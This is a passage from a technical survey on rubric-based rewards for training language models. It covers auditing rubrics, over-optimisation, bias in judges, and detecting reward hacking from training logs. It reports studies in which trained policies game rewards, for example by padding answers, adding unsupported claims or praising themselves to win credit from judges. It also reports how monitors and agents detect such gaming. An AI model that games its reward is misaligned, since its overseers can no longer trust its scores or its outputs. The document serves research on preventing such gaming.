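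Rubrics from eleven models failed on between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of 150 tasks. Every task was impossible and an attacker was trying to exploit the rubric, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary prompts. In a small test with no attacker, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the rubric never ranked a dishonest one first.

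On 45 harder tasks, chosen because rubrics had already failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written directly from the certificates failed on none of the 45, so the tasks can be graded properly. However, the verifier used the same certificates to determine what was false, so it would not have detected a mistake in them.

A generic rubric for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, which was no worse than the rubrics from seven of the eleven writers. *ImpossibleRubrics* suggests that detailed criteria can show an attacker exactly which false claim to make. The comparison is biased against the writers' rubrics because the researchers chose the hard tasks by looking for failures of such rubrics.

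Asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. As the mixed verdicts on redrawn rubrics showed, an audit of one draft is a poor guide to the next, so a developer should audit the drafts that training will use.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the verifier. The researchers kept 45 of Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether an attack was false:

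| Verifier | Rubrics counted as failing |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (76%) |

All three agreed on the 15 failures that Claude Opus 5 found. They disagreed about another 21, and no person has settled those cases. Anyone who reports a failure rate for a set of rubrics should therefore also name the verifier.

### What reading misses

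Readable criteria help only if someone reads them, and few people will read 13,000 specifications, about the number Weng and colleagues trained on. If an auditor reads 300 at random and finds no fault, some of the rest may still be faulty. When a share *p* of all the specifications is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in the sample is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 130 specifications are faulty. Lowering that limit to 13 would require reading about 2,700 specifications and finding no faults.

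The 1% limit assumes the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%, or 260 specifications.

Having a model read the rubrics may not solve the problem. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in 60 expert-written rubrics. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged and original versions and asked it to name the fault or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time, but it missed all 60 cases where a criterion gave the judge no basis for checking it. It also recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, so people would still have almost as much to check as before.

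A rubric's weights can be wrong even when every sentence in it is fine. Aich and colleagues compared the experts' weights with which criteria a panel of five simulated experts, played by GPT-5.5, considered essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the weights tended to give more points to less essential criteria. Because the panel was simulated, this is a reason to check those rubrics, not proof that the experts' weights were wrong.

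Omissions are harder to see than bad criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, many of them with a worse answer that was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria from the request alone, without seeing the answers. The team then measured how often judges picked the better answer:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
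|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is 22 to 28 points, and it barely depends on how strong the judge is. Sampling more rubrics didn't close it. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Two people would write somewhat different lists, so not every mismatch is an error, but the accuracy figures suggest that many of the missing criteria mattered.

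In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric only checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3%. A reader could agree with the arithmetic criterion and not notice that the important criterion was missing.

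People can find omissions in rubrics if they look for them. *C2* (2026) reports that researchers, reading blind, judged that 17 of 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B lacked a key requirement of the prompt. After training the model to write rubrics, they found the same problem in 8 of another 80.

Reading a rubric does not show whether the judge follows it. Even with human-written rubrics, the judges in Zhang and colleagues' test chose the worse answer in 15% to 27% of cases, although the right choice may be open to dispute in some of them. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

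*RubricEval* (2026) also found that widely used judges struggled with hard cases, but did better when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in even advanced models' checks of detailed criteria for research and coding tasks. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones.

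### A workable audit

A developer with 13,000 specifications could start by reviewing 300 chosen at random. Before opening each one, the reviewer should read the prompt and list what a good answer needs. Comparing this list with the rubric exposes omissions that the reviewer could miss if they read the rubric first.

The nine types of fault that Aich and colleagues describe make a reasonable checklist for the criteria themselves:

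- subjective wording
- nothing for the judge to check against
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't fit the task
- rules that reject valid alternatives
- repetition
- criteria that are easy to satisfy without doing the task well
- misplaced weights

The developer should also add some deliberately damaged specifications to the sample without telling the readers. If the readers catch half of these, the audit's upper limit on the fault rate is nearer 2% than 1%. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, or the catch rate will overstate how well the readers detect real faults.

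The developer should draw a second sample from prompts whose rubrics are likely to be faulty. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, three Claude models' rubrics failed on 52% to 60% of tasks with insufficient evidence and on 16% to 24% of those with conflicting sources, but never on tasks with a false premise. This sample should therefore include prompts that demand certainty. It should also include prompts on which every rollout fails the same criterion. The developer has to keep this sample separate from the first, because its fault rate can't be used to estimate the rate among the other prompts.

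When a sampled specification has a fault, auditors should search the full set for it, because correcting only the sample would leave nearly all the other faulty specifications in place. For example, if one rubric treats missing evidence as a probability of zero, a program can look for similar wording in the other 12,999. Written criteria allow this kind of search, an advantage that a single reward model lacks.

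The log should make it possible to reconstruct any score. For each one, it needs:

- the prompt and any documents supplied with it
- the exact version of the specification and its weights
- the models that wrote and judged, with their instructions
- the answer, the verdict on each criterion and the output of any code

Repairs to the criteria should also be recorded. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the model reviewing a proposed repair receives the old and new criteria, the answer that exposed the defect, and the verdicts on that answer under both versions. It must check that the new criteria still accept valid alternatives and add no requirements the task doesn't support.

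The tests should cover the specification's text and the judge separately. To test the text, the developer can have a model write the worst answer that still satisfies every criterion, then compare its score with that of an honest, competent answer. For some prompts, experts can also write their own rubrics, and the developer can check whether these rank answers the same way as the original rubrics, as *Rubricon* (2026) does on four benchmarks. To test the judge, people can grade a sample of the cases it has judged without seeing its verdicts. They should also decide the cases where two verifiers disagree, since those made up more than half of the disputed or confirmed failures in *ImpossibleRubrics*.

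A single reward model needs a different routine. The auditor can recover features from the preference data, pick out the unintended ones, and edit answers so that only one of those features changes. If adding headings to answer B raises its score above A's, the model is rewarding headings. Fixing this means changing the data and retraining. The auditor then has to rerun all the tests, because the new network may have learned something else.

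## Detecting when a model games the reward

An audit can only test a reward on answers someone thought to try, and the policy writes many more answers than those during training. If the policy learns to write answers that score higher than they deserve, the training curve looks the same as if the answers were improving. Detecting this requires a second measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on.

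The reward's design determines what a policy can exploit. A single reward model may associate length or headings with quality. With a shared rubric, one trick can work on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy the criterion "well-organized". A per-prompt specification leaves less room for such tricks, but the policy can still exploit its omissions and the judge's mistakes. A generative reward model's changing criteria are a less stable target, but the same network produces them all, so its tendencies influence each one.

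### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised policies against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. This decline is called over-optimisation.

The curve measures how far the policy has moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the log of how much more likely each answer has become. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain is roughly:

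gain = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model's size and its training data. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(*α*/*β*), about 2.7 times as far. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when *d* is 4.5, and by *d* = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started.

Doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

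How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit by treating optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve:

gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the spread of true quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the log term, increasing it further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling *M* raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7.

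They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log *M*, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the result indicates how the stopping point scales, but a developer would still have to measure where it lies.

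### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

The harm from a proxy's mistakes also depends on where they fall in the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that, when training with a KL penalty of strength *β* (a different *β* from the one above), the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/*β*). The highest-scoring answers therefore soon dominate.

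Suppose that answers from the starting policy have true ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy uses the same range of scores but may put the answers in the wrong order. The trained policy's chance of beating the starting policy is then:

win rate = ∫ *q*(*u*) e^(*u*/*β*) d*u* ÷ ∫ e^(*u*/*β*) d*u*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and *q*(*u*) is the true rank of the answer that the proxy scores at *u*. This table applies the formula to a correct proxy and to two that reverse the order of half the answers. A smaller *β* means harder optimisation:

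| *β* | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% |

When the proxy misjudges the best half of answers, true quality rises and then falls, whereas mistakes about the worst half have little effect. This calculation assumes that the proxy's score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers always get the same score, but real rewards also overrate particular styles. The formula weights answers by their proxy score, so a poor answer does just as much harm if its style earns it a top score.

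A rubric can't rank two excellent answers if both meet every criterion. *Chasing the Tail* addresses this by scoring answers from stronger models with the current rubric, taking the top two, and having GPT-4.1 add criteria that separate them. On one medical prompt, an added requirement for urgent imaging separated two answers that had tied.

Repeating this with four pairs of strong answers raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of good answers from 40.3% to 49.2%, or 47.9% when the answers came from a wider range of models. The team counted ties as wrong, so these figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts:

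| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined with one pair of stronger answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four pairs of stronger answers | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| The same, from more varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench gain is the more independent evidence. In longer runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics, or on rubrics refined with only one pair of answers, peaked early and declined quickly. Repeated refinement with varied strong answers delayed the decline until late in training.

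The team also gave an ordinary reward model 5,000 answers from other models, along with as many from the policy, but the extra answers didn't help. They note that reward models have learned from such answers when developers had millions of them. Rubrics may therefore make better use of a few excellent examples, which matters most in fields where data is scarce.

### Credit that an answer hasn't earned

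A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric.

Runs on the same subject differed only in the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% in both subjects. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training.

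Every 25 steps, the team checked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* ÷ Σ *wN*

Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if all three reference judges reject the credit. Suppose the training judge newly credits an answer about sertraline on three criteria, each with a weight of 2: steps in the dose, withdrawal symptoms and urgent signs. If the credit for urgent signs is the only one that all three reference judges reject, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. If one of them accepts that credit too, the rate is zero.

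| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of credits that are wrong can rise even when the policy isn't earning more false credit. If wrong credits stay at 40 per check while correct ones fall from 60 to 20, the share rises from 40% to 67%, so a developer should plot the counts too. Here, other measures confirm that the weak judge did harm. In medicine, the HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

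The remaining 15% to 21% is harder to interpret. On a measure of agreement with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and the three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the reference judges.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

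- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for a warning and a referral to the prescriber, and the judge accepts the warning alone.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The answer says to take things slowly, and the judge infers that it has explained reducing the dose in steps.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion asks for particular withdrawal symptoms, and the judge accepts a remark that the body needs time to adjust.

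The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first type and have little effect on the other two.

Random errors do much less harm than errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose score on a maths test rose from 5% to 72% even with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. In another experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 86% to below 1%.

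### A signal for when to stop

Running three reference judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each test prompt, and measured how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

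If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would if it could see it. The rubric is a useful target because the policy can follow it when it is visible. On medical prompts, the reference judges gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't.

In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, while that judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference judges' highest score. A developer could stop training when the gap is smallest, although the team ran each setup only once.

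The signal requires a written rubric to put in the prompt, so it isn't available for a single reward model. It also measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so the gap will keep closing even if following the rubric makes answers worse.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

That appears to have happened even with the strong judge. On 500 medical prompts, the three reference models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7 and without the rubrics, show what changed:

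| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might contain. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

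A long answer to the sertraline patient could meet all four original criteria and score 1.0 even if it also included a history of antidepressants and wrongly said that ibuprofen is safe to take freely with the drug. No criterion in the specification would lower the score for either addition, so a better judge would give the same four verdicts.

The judges without a rubric still had written instructions, which listed the five qualities in the table and required them to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. In effect, they used a shared rubric that valued brevity. A patient who wants thorough advice might give completeness more weight, but differences in preference can't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

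Judging with and without the rubric also conflicted less often on HealthBench prompts, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight concerned errors or unwanted content. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a clear majority verdict, judges preferred the trained policy when given the rubric but the original when not given it on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% of the team's own prompts.

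Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether different weights would prevent the decline. Adding more criteria about faults might not prevent it, since Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria made no difference to the trained policy. The new criteria would have to cover faults that actually appear in the policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't include a single reward model for comparison. A network that scores the whole answer could penalise padding, but it could also learn to reward length.

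### What a finite list can prove

The idea that a rubric always leaves something out has a mathematical version. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, show that for any finite list of criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, there is some true reward *R* that no weighted sum of them can predict better than a constant:

min over all weights of E[(*R* − Σ *αᵢcᵢ* − *β*)²] = Var(*R*)

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in space. A finite list of criteria spans only finitely many dimensions. If answers can vary in more dimensions than that, some direction is perpendicular to every criterion, and the theorem takes that direction as the true reward.

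Two criteria are enough for an example. Suppose one checks whether an answer recommends lowering the dose now, and the other whether it recommends staying on the current dose:

| Recommends lowering it | Recommends staying on it | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 (contradicts itself) |
| no | no | 0 (gives no advice) |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, half of the answers that meet a given criterion are good, and so are half of those that don't. No choice of weights helps, but the rule "meets exactly one criterion" predicts quality perfectly from the same two verdicts, so the failure here comes from adding the verdicts.

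The theorem proves only that some unmeasurable reward exists, not that the quality a developer cares about is unmeasurable. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues present it as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and they use it to argue for criteria tailored to each prompt. But a tailored rubric is also a finite list, so the theorem applies to it too, as it does to a single reward model, whose score is a list of one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one design over another. Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex rewards, which is more than the theorem proves.

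### Changing the reward to make it harder to exploit

A criterion is easier to game if it counts at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore leave out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria and draw a new selection at every step. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, so their scores stay comparable. The change needs no extra calls to the judge.

Suppose training keeps each criterion with probability 1 − *f*. An answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by that factor, which dividing by the standard deviation cancels, but the lead also becomes noisier:

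variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × Σ (lead from each criterion)²

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points on the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four. With *f* at 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the policy gets a less reliable signal from the answer that depends on one criterion. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

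They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. With the full medical rubrics, Claude's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%:

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best score | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best score | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
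|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with and without dropout differ much less than the later ones, so a developer who can stop training at the peak gains little from dropout. Dropout mainly helps when training continues past the peak, and even then the score still falls. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts also did worse, perhaps because it increased the pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

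Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this improved scores further.

Developers can also repair the rubrics before training. The RubricArmor system (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*, 2026) has a model write a poor answer that meets every criterion. In one example, a rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

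The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for first drafts and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

In training, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% with RubricArmor, compared with 30.2% with first-draft rubrics and 28.9% before training. These final scores don't show whether the repairs delay the point where real quality starts to fall. A repair also fixes only the defects the attacking model finds. For example, a check that Paris is in Europe won't catch a false claim about its population.

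An overall score could reflect errors that no criterion names. Weng and colleagues combine such a score with the rubric, and the medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the weight it would need to offset the rubric's gain. In those results, training raised the share of the rubric that answers met from 0.29 to 0.43, while the overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89, or from 0.65 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the combined score would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.45. The two changes would cancel if the overall rating had about 0.8 times the rubric's weight.

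This calculation uses only finished answers. A policy trained on the combined reward would write differently and might learn to exploit the overall score too. But the result raises a doubt about Weng and colleagues' schedule, which reduces the overall score's weight from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. In the dropout experiment, real quality began to fall around step 240. A developer worried about hacking might do better to keep the overall score throughout training.

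### Finding the moment in the training logs

It is hard to test a method for detecting hacking when nobody knows when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an environment called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the biased feature

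The feature might be certain words, a set format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The team dates the start of hacking to when the reward has diverged from the ordinary score and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight setups. Ordinary training on health prompts raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bias for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

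The team then built an agent to find the starting point from the logs alone. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the ordinary judge's score or the added bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a guess about the shortcut, measures how often it appears, and narrows down when it began:

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
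| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Hacking began early when the ratio was near 1 or above, but took hundreds of steps to appear when successful answers rarely had the feature. A short trial run can therefore show no hacking even though the reward has a serious flaw.

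The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs but estimated its start less accurately, while monitors that read each step separately missed it in three. The format estimate was 82 steps late, but that start is hard to define because different thresholds put it anywhere from step 301 to 443.

All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had one deliberately added bias, and the policy was a single small model. In an ordinary run, several weaknesses may develop together, and the agent's alarm would be a reason to have people or reference judges compare answers from before and after the suspected step.

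## Tracking changes in the values a reward carries

Comparing answers from before and after a suspected step shows how the policy has changed. But the reward can change too, or it can carry values that nobody chose. Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four different problems:

- A reward takes on values from its base model, the language model it started as, and nobody notices.
- A developer replaces the model that writes the criteria or judges the answers, and the new one applies a different standard.
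- A fixed standard goes stale because the policy now writes different answers.
- A person or a model rewrites the criteria during training.

They affect the designs differently:

| | Inherited values | Replaced model | Stale standard | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single reward model** | In every score | Only on retraining | Yes | Has none to rewrite |
| **Shared rubric** | Through the judge | When the judge changes | Yes | One edit affects every prompt |
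| **Generative reward model** | In criteria and scores | Only on retraining | Less, since criteria can follow the answers | At every scoring |
| **Per-prompt specification** | Through writer and judge | When either changes | Yes, if fixed | Only if the system revises them |

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Preference training only partly changes the language model that a reward model starts from. Christian and colleagues measured what remains by extending their earlier search over one-word answers. They had ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad. The team then compared the ranks of words that experts had sorted into categories. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion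 words, such as "friends", concern relationships.

When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for something bad, so they don't just reflect how common the words are. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

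A second word list covered authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The two families differed on all five when the prompt asked for something good, but the difference clearly reversed only for care when the prompt asked for something bad. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases, which is weaker evidence of a difference in values.

The agency and communion difference was already present in the base models. Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency words and Gemma 2 2B communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. The team also treated the difference between the two models as if a reward had caused it. In training with a KL penalty, a reward raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to its score, so a change in log-probability reveals the implied reward. Very rare tokens can have large changes that no user would ever see, so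 the team weighted each change by the token's average probability:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

Here *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. A word whose probability rises from 5% to 50% scores 0.63. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log change three times as large but scores almost zero. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the team tried, with up to 70 billion parameters.

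### How much preference data it takes

The ten reward models came from different developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. One dataset, from Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

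In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

The amount of data mattered, while its source made little difference. Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and other models may need more. Reward models built on Qwen, which leans towards communion even more than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team had a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

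The controlled runs show that two developers can use identical preference data and get rewards with different values. But the runs used small models and updated them through a small set of added weights, so full training might remove more of the difference. They also don't show what happens with 26 million pairs, the number used for Skywork-Reward-V2. A reward that leans towards agency might give a higher score to a sertraline answer that stresses the patient's own choice, and one that leans towards communion might give a higher score to an answer that suggests telling family, but one-word answers can't confirm this.

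### Whether judges and writers inherit values too

Specification writers and judges start from the same base models, so the same leanings could affect their rubrics or verdicts. Christian and colleagues tested only reward models, and the evidence on judges is about related biases.

One value a reward can carry is a preference for familiar writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges the same written criteria. On HealthBench, they compared each judge's scores with a panel's and corrected for the judge's general strictness. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by about 11 points out of 100 and those of larger models in its family by 6 to 8. GPT-5 overrated its own by more than 4. The Llama judges showed no such preference. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to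 the bias, and the sertraline rubric includes a criterion about urgent help.

In GRPO, a constant bonus for outputs from the judge's own model family cancels out, as does the judge's overall severity. The bonus matters if some rollouts resemble the judge's writing more than others do, because the policy can then increase its reward by imitating the judge.

A judge may also supply a value that the criteria leave out. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open models how two answers compared on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to output "underdetermined" if each answer was better on something. They got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, its choice followed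 the majority of the criteria, a rule the instructions had banned.

With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the criteria leave out. When GPT-6.1-sol read real answers under such criteria, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Explicit weights solve this if code adds up the verdicts, but they may not if the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating, the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. The six judges came from different families but followed the same majority rule, so this isn't evidence that each family has its own values.

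Less is known about the models that write specifications. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written rubrics contained significantly more criteria of low necessity than human-written ones, and one such rubric required particular software tools but did not account for the task being impossible. This shows that models and people write rubrics with different priorities, but not which of those priorities come from a base model. A direct test would be to give models from several families the same prompts and count how often their criteria reward independence and how often they reward support from others. A developer can run this test on the text of the specifications.

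### Replacing the writer or the judge

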